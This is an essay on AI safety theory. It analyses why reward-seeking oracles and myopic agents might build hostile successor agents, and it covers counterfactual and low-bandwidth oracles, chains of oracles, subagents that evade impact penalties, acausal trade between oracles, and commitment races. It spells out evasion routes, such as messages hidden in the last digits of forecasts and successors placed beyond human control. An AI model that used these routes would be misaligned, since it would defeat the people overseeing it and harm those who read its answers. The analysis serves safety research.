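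Punishing failure helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent can go back to honest work if its successor fails. Its expected reward from building is then (p + (1 − p)h)(m − k), and the threshold falls from 9 steps to about 7.2.

If the agent is going to build, it should start at once, because each step of honest work beforehand adds 0.7 but takes away a later step worth 0.9 on average. Starting at once might not be best if the agent needed time to learn about its surroundings before it could build anything.

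### Short episodes and late scores

The model gives designers a reason to keep episodes short. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) describes a training method that optimises only for immediate reward. To keep the agent useful for longer tasks, an overseer also rewards each action according to how much the overseer thinks the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

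In the model above, a building step would then earn only the overseer's approval. The agent has no reason to learn an opaque plan that pays off several steps later, because the overseer won't approve of steps with no visible use. It could still learn single steps that look better than they are. *MONA* accepts this trade-off on the grounds that cheating within one step is easier to deal with than cheating across many.

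Even a one-step episode can be long enough for a successor to raise the score, if the score is finalized late. The factory oracle took only one step, but its score stayed open all night. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each hour, a running successor that hasn't yet reached the database has a 50% chance of reaching it. Its chance of having succeeded after t hours is 1 − 0.5^t. After about 2.3 hours, this exceeds the 0.8 that an honest answer would earn. If the engineer enters a final score within two hours, the oracle does better by answering honestly. If she waits twelve hours, the plan is almost certain to work.

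Early scoring isn't always possible. Nobody can grade a forecast of next week's share prices until next week, and it may take years to learn whether a research project was worth funding.

### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to stay safe even if the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that release brings the maximum reward. An intelligent oracle with no further restrictions would choose that answer. An answer that gets someone to start a powerful successor plays the same role here.

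Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate readers, but if it got no reward, it would also have no incentive to give a useful answer. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic grader waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

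Write E for an erasure, I_E for a number that is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F for the quantity in question and o for the oracle's answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle maximises its expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Since the oracle can earn reward only after an erasure, its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

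Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time and the oracle considers printing the design of a hostile agent. When there is no erasure, people read the design and may build the agent, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at 0. After an erasure, the oracle can earn a reward, but nobody sees the design and the grader marks it as a bad forecast. An honest forecast would earn more after an erasure and the same 0 otherwise.

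This design works even if the score arrives late. If the question is about a share price in three months, the grader can wait three months, because an unread answer can't influence anything in the meantime. However, the grader must be impossible to manipulate, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it is. They also warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. People might read the second oracle's answer, and the first oracle would then be forecasting a world influenced by that answer. Trades between several counterfactual oracles raise a further problem, which depends on commitment.

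Because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, it can be wrong about what happens when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. So when the network correctly predicted that a company would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, and people then saw it, the company made 7.8.

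The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By the same formula, the only published prediction that would come true for that company is 10.5. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore have an incentive to predict 10.5, which would inflate the profit. The experiment shows that the counterfactual design avoids this incentive and how much accuracy it loses by doing so. It didn't test escape, because the network could print only numbers and had no way to bring about a successor.

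The safety argument also depends on the oracle already knowing how to maximise its reward. An oracle still learning by trial and error might print something dangerous by accident, and people would read most of its output. A working design for a hostile agent seems very unlikely to turn up by chance, but the reward rule doesn't prevent it.

### An oracle limited to short answers

The low-bandwidth oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

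People read these answers and act on them before the reward is settled. Suppose the oracle has to pick the share that will do best over the next week from a list of n companies. A week later, if its choice came r-th, it gets

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. The oracle might do well by naming a share that will rise because people buy it on the oracle's advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

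This oracle would still print the design of a helpful successor if a permitted answer were long enough to contain it, so only the length limit makes it safe. A counterfactual oracle can safely give answers of any length because it gains nothing from a successor.

The restriction on length makes the episodic-reward assumption crucial. If an oracle cared about its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together. *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, describes both designs as episodic. Each oracle gets its reward by the end of a single episode, and nobody asks it anything else before then. That also rules out a long conversation to clarify an answer.

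Using a new oracle for each question doesn't fully solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The designers ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This causes no problem if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, both rewards are still undecided when they combine the halves, and the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

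### A chain of CDT oracles

Armstrong later described a longer version in which low-bandwidth oracles answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. Together, N answers specify a hostile agent. If people build it, the agent gives every oracle the maximum reward before that oracle's episode ends.

The last oracle sees N − 1 pieces of the design and adds the final one if the hostile agent would bring it more reward than an honest answer. The oracle before it can predict this, so it adds its own piece for the same reason, and so on back to the first. None of them needs to make a promise, because each later oracle will find it worthwhile to continue when its turn comes.

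A CDT agent joins the chain because the next oracle reads its answer and responds to it, so the answer causes what follows. If the oracles answered simultaneously, without seeing one another's answers, none could prompt another this way, and Armstrong considered that arrangement safe for CDT agents. But a CDT oracle would still send its piece if it expected all the others to send theirs, so the arrangement's safety depends on what the oracles expect.

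A counterfactual oracle has no reason to add a piece. If people read its answer, the hostile agent may come into existence, but the oracle's reward is already 0. If there is an erasure, the oracle can still earn a reward, but its piece is missing from the design that people see, so its answer can't help create the agent.

Long chains of low-bandwidth oracles might be fragile. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8, a completed chain earns 1, a broken chain earns 0, and each later oracle has a 99% chance of adding the right piece. The first oracle gains by starting the chain only if 0.99^(N−1) is greater than 0.8, which allows at most 22 others to follow it. At 5 bits each, the 23 oracles could produce a message of 115 bits, about the length of a 14-character password. However, a message could be designed to tolerate a few missing pieces, and more reliable oracles could support a longer chain.

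Prompt scoring also limits the chain. If designers ask one question a day and every score stays open for 30 days, an oracle has a reason to cooperate only in plans that will raise its score within 30 days. About 30 oracles can have open scores at once, and their answers total about 150 bits. Designers would need to keep both each answer and this total below the length of a dangerous message.

### Why would the successor serve its maker?

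So far, the successor has always done what its maker wanted. But the successor is meant to be more intelligent than its maker, and the maker can't check all of its plans in advance. If the maker could work out those plans in detail, it would have little need for a successor.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this robust delegation. The maker has all the power while it decides what to build, but the successor is far more intelligent once it is running. The maker therefore needs to trust the successor to pursue the right goal without being able to predict exactly how. The survey calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection. An everyday example is a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and trusts themselves to handle the individual turns and traffic later.

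This trust is hard to justify formally. If the maker trusts any conclusion that an agent like itself could prove, it accepts the principle "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this principle for a particular P can already prove P. A system that accepted it for every statement could therefore prove false ones too. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

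Agents that trust their future selves without a reason can avoid the contradiction, but they may put off a task forever because they always expect to do it later. The formal solutions so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one.

A reward-maximising agent may not need a formal solution, since it only needs a good enough bet. Its goal is also easier to hand over than most people's. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people don't know exactly what they want, and that a powerful optimiser can turn a small mistake in a stated goal into a large one. The factory oracle wants a 1 in a particular database entry until the score becomes final. A successor that seized the database to put it there would do exactly what the oracle wanted, even though this would be a disaster for the company.

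The oracle can also be careless and still gain from making a successor. In the m-step model, suppose there is a 95% chance that the successor works and a 90% chance that a working successor serves its maker. Then p = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the threshold rises only from 9 steps to just over 11. A working successor that doesn't serve its maker might do enormous harm to everyone else, but the maker only receives a reward of 0, the same as for a bad answer.

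A myopic agent also has no particular reason to make its successor myopic. The factory oracle's objective doesn't cover what happens after the score is final, so it has no reason to give its successor an off switch for the next morning. Demski and Garrabrant notice a similar gap in quantilizers, which limit how hard they optimise by choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of actions. A quantilizer that builds another agent has no special reason to give it the same limit.

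This assumes that the maker can choose the successor's goals. If the maker can only start an agent that already has its own goals, it needs some kind of bargain with that agent, and it faces the birthday-cake problem of why the agent would keep its side of the bargain afterwards.

### Limits that apply only to the maker

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes several cases in which an agent programs its successor for its own purposes. The cases involve impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world too much. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. The hope is that an agent that keeps this ability constant won't accumulate power.

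In Armstrong's example, an agent on a grid earns reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the agent itself could reach a red button. If pressing the red button is worth 1 and each move of delay multiplies this by γ, the agent's ability to press it from d moves away is γ^d. The agent can assemble three nearby pieces into a second robot, called a subagent.

The first version of the penalty compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that turn. The agent assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to wait for two turns and then do as it pleases, and attaches the legs last. None of these steps changes how quickly the agent could walk to the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which is exactly what the penalty compares its actions with, so the penalty stays at zero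 whatever the subagent does.

A second version compares the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start. Suppose this version penalises only increases in ability, and the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Taking that route incurs a penalty because it brings the agent within easy reach of the red button. The agent can avoid the penalty by staying where it is and sending the subagent.

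This works only if the subagent doesn't take orders. If the agent could tell it to turn towards the red button, the agent's own ability would increase as the subagent approached, so the agent does better by giving up control. Armstrong compares such a subagent to a boulder rolling past the button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn makes no sense, and much the same is true of a subagent with a fixed program.

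The result is different if the agent is penalized for losing abilities. An agent that gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent incurs a penalty because it can no longer reach the red button. The agent can avoid the penalty by making the subagent obey its orders, including orders it never intends to give. *Appendix*, a companion post on how a subagent could become powerful, adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to hold its maker's expected rewards fixed and so keep the penalty low.

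Armstrong concludes that, in general, an agent can evade a penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions. Episodic reward has a related weakness because it limits which rewards an agent cares about, but not what that agent builds.

The examples are small worlds in which the agent can program its subagent perfectly. A realistic penalty would involve many goals and therefore many more constraints. Armstrong expects a powerful agent to cope with these, partly because it would have many more actions available and only has to reduce the penalty. One reader of the post suspected that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from humans. The obvious fix, penalising any high level of ability in the agent's surroundings, might give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

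### When the incentive exists

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give a general way to check whether an agent could have such an incentive. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

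For the factory oracle, the path is

answer → engineer runs the program → successor → score → reward

Early scoring prevents the successor from affecting the score. A strict enough length limit prevents a single answer from leading to the successor, but in a chain of oracles, that answer can still do so through later answers.

A path in a diagram shows only that one thing can depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. For example, a single diagram of the whole counterfactual oracle set-up contains a path from the answer through its readers to the quantity F and then to the reward. The apparent incentive disappears only when the two cases are drawn separately, because the reward is fixed at 0 if people read the answer, and nobody reads the answer if there is an erasure.

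Everitt and colleagues also examine changes to the agent itself. In their example, an agent should move diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks behind, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. Two squares on the grid also switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

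One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. At time k, the agent then maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future states S_t, where Θ_k is the reward function at time k, rather than the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the function in place at each later time t. The agent can then no longer raise its score by creating a successor that rewrites the reward function.

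The agent's next actions depend on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user, keeps its mistaken function and collects rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds.

The remedy doesn't remove every reason to build a successor. Suppose the company replaces the engineer's score with a program that reads the factory's electricity meter. An agent that judges plans by this program has no reason to have it rewritten, but it could still benefit from a successor that interfered with the meter. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering, which affects the information that the reward function receives and needs its own solution. The agent would also benefit from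 a successor that found a better way to save energy without any tampering.

The remedy also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the rest of the world. If other agents can read it, an agent may want to change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

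## What does pre-commitment add?

So far, every agent that helped to build a successor could see how its own part would be rewarded. Some bargains are harder to make because one party may have to act first and trust the other, or both may have to take a risk at the same time without consulting each other. Agents that can fix their later actions in advance can sometimes make such bargains, even if each cares only about the current episode.

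### A deal between one episode and the next

In the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives an agent 1 point and costs the next episode's agent 10. An agent's total therefore depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | 1 | −9 |
| Agent refrains | 0 | −10 |

Pressing gains an agent 1 point whatever its predecessor did, so a CDT agent presses. If every agent presses, the first gets 1 point because it has no predecessor, and each later agent gets −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. A deal under which everyone refrains therefore leaves the agents after the first 9 points better off, since each gives up 1 point and avoids losing 10. The post describes the deal as an offer by the agent at time T to refrain if and only if the agent at T − 1 refrains.

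It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this. When agent T acts, its predecessor has finished and can't punish it for cheating. The offer also gives a myopic predecessor no reason to refrain, since agent T's good behaviour benefits only agent T + 1. CDT agents would accept the offer only if it were reversed, so that each agent refrains only if it can read the next agent's program and see that the next agent will refrain too. An agent that pressed would then lose 10 points, because its predecessor would have foreseen this and pressed too. But all the agents would need to bind themselves before the first one acted, since each would want to press once its turn came.

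*Open Problems with Myopia* relies instead on superrationality, a term Oesterheld credits to Douglas Hofstadter. The agents reason alike, they know this, and they know that the others know it. An agent that cheated could therefore be confident that its predecessor had cheated too, which keeps the agents cooperating without exchanging messages.

The agents don't have to be exact copies. Suppose an agent thinks its predecessor refrained with probability q if it refrains itself, and with probability p if it presses. It expects −10(1 − q) from refraining and 1 − 10(1 − p) from pressing, so it refrains when

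q − p > 0.1

It is enough, for example, for the agent's own choice to move its estimate from 45% to 60%. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) could accept these probabilities and press anyway.

In the post's last sentence on this case, agents accept the superrational reasoning and press the button. This looks like a slip, since the preceding argument is for not pressing.

The deal also fails if the agents know their positions in the sequence and can work out what their predecessors did. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains a point by pressing. The second can work this out, so its own choice gives it no evidence about the first agent's, and it presses too. The third can predict that, so it also presses, as does every agent after it. *Open Problems with Myopia* assumes only that each agent thinks it probably has predecessors.

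The game is meant to model deception during training. An early version of a system might give up some reward so that training does not change later versions, expecting that even earlier versions did the same for it. It is less clear what the 10 points would be in a real system. The post suggests continued existence, or the small chance of being the version that the developers deploy. Another forum post, *Non-myopia stories*, lists trade with other models among six ways a myopic system could come to behave non-myopically.

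### Two oracles that build agents for each other

Each agent in the button game gets reward from the agent before it and gives reward to the one after. Armstrong also found a bargain in which two agents, both counterfactual oracles, reward each other. Each oracle can earn a reward only if an erasure hides its own answer. Suppose the erasures E₁ and E₂ happen independently, with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. Oracle i (i = 1, 2) can send an honest answer xᵢ or a manipulative answer yᵢ.

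If people read y₁, they end up building a hostile agent, and this agent makes y₂ the best answer that oracle 2 could have given. It needn't break into oracle 2's computer to do so. If oracle 2's question was about a share price, the agent can push the price to the figure in y₂. In the same way, y₂ leads to an agent that makes y₁ the best answer for oracle 1. There are four cases:

- An erasure hides both answers. Nobody builds anything, and honest answers score best.
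- An erasure hides only oracle 1's answer. If people read y₂, they build an agent that rewards y₁.
- An erasure hides only oracle 2's answer. If people read y₁, they build an agent that rewards y₂.
- People read both answers. Neither oracle gets any reward, whatever it sent.

A single counterfactual oracle gains nothing from a successor, because the successor exists only when the oracle's reward is already 0. With two oracles, one oracle's successor can serve the other. Each oracle gives help when its own reward is 0 anyway and receives help when it can still earn a reward. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes the messages themselves as the trade, since each contains the design of an agent that would give the other oracle the maximum reward.

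An illustration with invented numbers shows what the oracles stand to gain. Oracle 1 needs to consider only the cases in which its own answer is hidden. Suppose that oracle 2's answer is then hidden with probability 0.01. An honest answer earns 0.8 if there is no hostile agent and 0 if there is one. A manipulative answer earns 1 if there is a hostile agent and 0 otherwise. Oracle 1's expected rewards are then:

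| | Oracle 2 sends x₂ | Oracle 2 sends y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 sends x₁ | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Oracle 1 sends y₁ | 0 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column follows from oracle 2's 1% chance of erasure. If oracle 2 sends y₂, people read it 99% of the time and build the hostile agent. Oracle 1 then earns 0.8 for an honest answer only in the remaining 1% of cases, an expected reward of 0.008. For a manipulative answer, it earns a reward of 1 in 99% of cases. The table for oracle 2 is the same with the roles reversed.

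If oracle 1's answer is also hidden only 1% of the time, the bargain raises its expected reward per question from 0.008 to 0.0099. To gain 0.0019 each, the oracles expose people to at least one manipulative answer 99.99% of the time. People read both answers 98.01% of the time, so they may build a hostile agent while neither oracle earns anything.

### The first to commit decides the outcome

Both (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither oracle can gain by changing its answer alone. If both are honest, an oracle that switches to a manipulative answer goes from 0.8 to 0. If both are manipulative, an oracle that switches to honesty goes from 0.99 to 0.008. The oracles prefer the manipulative equilibrium, but either would lose by switching to it alone.

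Oracle 1's choice therefore depends on the probability r it gives to oracle 2 sending y₂. A manipulative answer is worth 0.99r and an honest one is worth 0.8(1 − r) + 0.008r, so the manipulative answer is better once r is above about 45%.

A commitment can push r past this point. Suppose oracle 2 follows FDT, oracle 1 follows CDT, and they know each other's code. Oracle 2 commits to y₂ before oracle 1 decides. Oracle 1 sees this in the code and treats it as fixed. It then compares 0.99 with 0.008 and sends y₁, as CDT recommends, which helps to create a hostile agent.

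Oracle 2 may not even have to act early if it is the kind of agent that will send y₂ whatever oracle 1 has done, and oracle 1 can work this out. Armstrong compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the predictor's move before choosing. An FDT agent can still gain from being predictable in that version, and oracle 2 has a similar reason to make its decision-making easy for oracle 1 to model.

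Armstrong concludes that this arrangement is much closer to trade than to extortion, because both oracles do better than if they had been honest. In the illustration, each gets 0.99 instead of 0.8, whereas successful extortion would leave its target worse off than if the extortionist had never turned up. He initially compares the arrangement to extortion because oracle 2 can commit itself and the CDT oracle can't commit to resisting. Oracle 1 is still under some pressure, since it would have earned 0.8 for an honest answer and now gets only 0.008 if it refuses to go along. Armstrong considers the line between trade and extortion hard to draw in general. The trade harms the people who asked the questions, who have no part in it.

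He also writes that two CDT oracles won't trade with each other, but the payoff table supports a weaker claim. CDT gives them no way to coordinate a switch from honest answers to manipulative ones, though if each already expects the other to manipulate, it doesn't lead them back to honest answers.

One commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* described two oracles that don't bargain or pursue a reward. One forecasts share prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates the world as it would be without its own answer. In the crop oracle's simulation, the other oracle's prices encode the design of a hostile agent. People build the agent, which controls the harvest so that the yields also encode its design, and the crop oracle accurately reports those yields. The share-price oracle reaches its forecast in the same way, so each forecast is correct given the other.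 The commenter wasn't sure how dangerous this would be. Many harmless pairs of forecasts are presumably also consistent, and nothing in the example makes the oracles likely to end up with this one. But an oracle that wants reward and can commit has a reason to steer towards it.

### A successor can be the commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. An unconditional commitment by one party may be the easiest to arrange, because that party only needs a way to change its own options or incentives. Conditional commitments can achieve more. Under one American scheme, states commit their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

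Whether an agent needs a conditional or an unconditional commitment depends on the game. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that one-sided commitments can't bring about mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, since the other player does best by exploiting them. Two players can reach it if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. The button game has the same difficulty, because pressing is better whatever anyone else does. In the two-oracle game, an unconditional commitment to y₂ is enough because it makes y₁ the best reply.

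An agent can make a commitment binding by creating a successor agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The original AI might later prefer to do something else, but the subagents will still follow their instructions. This is like paying the baker upfront in the birthday-cake example.

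In the two-oracle trade, the successor agent is the reason for the bargain and also enforces it. Oracle 1's message describes an agent that will reward oracle 2, so anyone who builds the agent carries out oracle 1's side of the deal. Armstrong points out that the agent will most likely be able to see what the oracles did, which would let it check whether oracle 2 has done its part. He therefore doesn't regard the bargain as true acausal trade, in which the parties never interact, and he concludes that a method he had suggested earlier for preventing acausal trade wouldn't work here.

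Strong commitments can make AI systems harder for people to oversee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that AI agents may struggle to win trust, partly because their deployers can easily create or destroy them. Commitment devices would help, but some commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene. An agent that wanted others to rely on its successor would then have a reason to put the successor beyond human control, even if it had no other reason to do so.

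### When everyone wants to commit first

Commitments can also go badly for the agents that make them. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If one does this and the other finds out before committing, the other can settle for 40%. But each side needs time to verify the other's commitment. If both lock in their demands during this delay, their successors will together demand 120% of the resource and be unable to back down.

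The faster two AIs act, the more likely they are to commit before either can verify the other's commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that verification takes one day and each AI commits at a random moment within a ten-day period. The chance that the two commitments fall within a day of each other is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both commit at a random moment in the first two days, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

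Daniel Kokotajlo gives the general argument in *The Commitment Races problem*, which concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at once, they crash.

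Agents know least when they start. They would benefit collectively from learning more about the world and each other before committing themselves, but each does better by committing before the others. Committing first doesn't have to mean committing earlier in time. An agent's choices at any point in its reasoning respond to the commitments it has learned about by then, so thinking longer can put it at a disadvantage, and it may prefer to commit before it works out what another agent has decided.

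In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

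For example, suppose each AI gets 0 from a war and at most 1 from a settlement. The second can get the full 1 as long as the first takes no more than 0.5. After that, each extra 0.1 for the first reduces the second's payoff by 0.2. The Nash solution gives 0.5 to the first AI and 1 to the second, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds. If the first has committed to fight unless it gets two-thirds, and the second has committed to fight unless it gets 1, no settlement satisfies both. Either rule would have allowed a settlement if both AIs had adopted it.

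One objection is that a clever agent would foresee the problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has become that clever. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can by changing its own code, could make its commitments more credible, and might care less about its reputation. He adds that people do carry out such threats when nobody is keeping order. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for the argument would fall for others like it and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. The argument shows why the pressure to commit early exists, but how strong it would be depends on how easily real systems can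 bind themselves and inspect one another.

A race to commit first would be harmless for the two oracles in the payoff table, since both want the same outcome. The race would matter if they could choose between two hostile agents. Suppose design A would earn oracle 1 a reward of 1 and oracle 2 only 0.85, design B would do the reverse, and mismatched designs would earn them nothing. Each oracle then wants to commit first. If they commit to different designs at the same time, both get 0, whereas honest answers would have earned each of them 0.8. This would be little comfort to people, because the answers they read would still contain designs for hostile agents.

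The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to use what it calls safe Pareto improvements to reduce the damage from such collisions. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, agents could agree in advance to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An agent could also give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than its maker's, so that others threaten that goal instead. A hasty commitment could rule out these options. These remedies address conflict between agents, though, so they would not help if two oracles easily reached a bargain that harmed people.

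### How well must the oracles know each other?

Oracle 2's commitment works because oracle 1 can read it in the code. Open-source game theory studies situations like this, where each player submits a program that receives the other's source code before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can improve its expected payoff by replacing its program after seeing the other's.

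Reading each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every Nash equilibrium in which the players choose definite actions also exists as a program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other's code and always take those actions. In the two-oracle game, a pair of programs that always send honest answers is therefore as stable as a pair that always send manipulative ones. Oracle 2 moves both oracles to the manipulative equilibrium because it commits first and oracle 1 adapts. If oracle 1 were as firmly committed to x₁, oracle 2 would do best to send x₂.

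Reading another agent's program is also hard in practice. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), early program equilibria were brittle because they depended on the two programs matching exactly. If each program simulates the other instead, the result can be an endless loop. The paper also cites a result that simulation can leave players worse off by making new threats possible. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But those opponents were short Python programs for simple games, and a large neural network is much harder to read.

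Oracle 1 sends y₁ if it thinks the probability that oracle 2 has committed to y₂ is above about 45%. Suppose it starts out thinking this probability is 5%, and otherwise expects an honest answer. It then examines oracle 2's code with a test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not oracle 2 has committed. A positive result raises the probability to only 32%, so oracle 1 answers honestly. If the test is right 99% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to 84%, and oracle 1 sends y₁.

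Oracle 2 also has no reason to bluff. If it intended to answer honestly, it wouldn't want oracle 1 to send y₁, because people might then build a hostile agent that made oracle 2's honest answer worthless. So even a weak signal that oracle 2 means to send y₂ is somewhat credible. In the button game, an agent does have a reason to bluff, because it wants its predecessor to refrain even if it intends to press.

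Two copies of the same model would have a further advantage, because each could learn about the other by examining itself. A company that ran many copies of one oracle would therefore give them much of the mutual knowledge that the bargain requires. But the copies could still reach different answers if they were asked different questions.

The 45% threshold also assumes that a failed attempt at manipulation earns nothing. Armstrong notes that an oracle could put its message in the least significant part of its answer and lose little reward. Suppose a forecast with a message hidden in its last few digits still earns 0.79 when there is no hostile agent. The threshold then falls from 45% to about 1%, and in the example above, oracle 1's initial 5% would be enough without any test. In practice, though, few forecasts have enough digits to hold the design of an agent. A commenter on Armstrong's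 post similarly argued that the danger depends on the number of significant figures.

Designers could make the bargain unprofitable by having a single random event hide both answers at once. People would then never read one oracle's message while the other could still earn a reward. The erasures don't have to coincide perfectly. Let c be the probability that oracle 2's answer is hidden, given that oracle 1's is. With the original numbers, if oracle 2 sends y₂, oracle 1 gets 1 − c from a manipulative answer and 0.8c from an honest one. Manipulation is no longer the best reply once c is above 1/1.8, or about 56%.

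Building just one oracle, or using one erasure for all of them, helps only if each oracle is sure that this is the case, as another commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* pointed out. An oracle that isn't sure could design an agent that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same for it. It wouldn't need to know any other oracle's code, because the agent could do the checking later. Even an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather might try this if it suspected that others existed. The commenter who gave that example worried that the problem could appear early in oracle development, because it affects oracles that know less. Another participant answered that the plan needs a hostile agent to appear before the forecast comes due, and another oracle whose answer is hidden at that time, so it might be unlikely to succeed at first.

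### Would the successor pay?

All of these bargains assume that the hostile agent will hand out the promised rewards. Once it exists, the oracles can do nothing more for it. The birthday-cake problem returns if the agent takes power and would rather use its resources for something else.

One answer is that an oracle can design the agent with the goal of giving oracle 2 the maximum reward, so that the agent needs no further reason to do so. This requires the oracle to specify the goal correctly, which is the problem of robust delegation again. Oracle 1 has little incentive to take care, because its own reward is already 0 whenever people read its design. It takes care only if it expects oracle 2's agent to inspect the hidden answer and reject a careless one. That agent should be good at telling careful answers from careless ones, since it would probably be more capable than either oracle.

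It is harder to explain why an agent with goals of its own should sacrifice reward for another agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a game in which a newly created agent can press STOP to receive 1 point, or DEFERENCE to lose 1 point and give its predecessor 10. Once created, the agent does better by 2 points if it presses STOP. But if the predecessor can predict which button the agent will press before deciding whether to create it, only an agent that would press DEFERENCE gets created. As in Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent can meet this condition, while a CDT agent presses STOP. The predecessor may be able to predict the agent's choice by reasoning about it, without simulating the agent.

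Armstrong described an earlier problem with counterfactual oracles, which another forum user had pointed out to him. Its outcome depends on whether the hostile agent reasons this way. Suppose that on Monday someone asks an oracle to forecast Wednesday's share price, and that other people will release a hostile agent on Tuesday in any case. The agent would rather exist on Monday. If the oracle's answer contains instructions for building the agent, people who read it might build the agent a day early. If an erasure hides the answer, the agent still arrives on Tuesday, finds the hidden instructions, and can set Wednesday's price to match the oracle's forecast.

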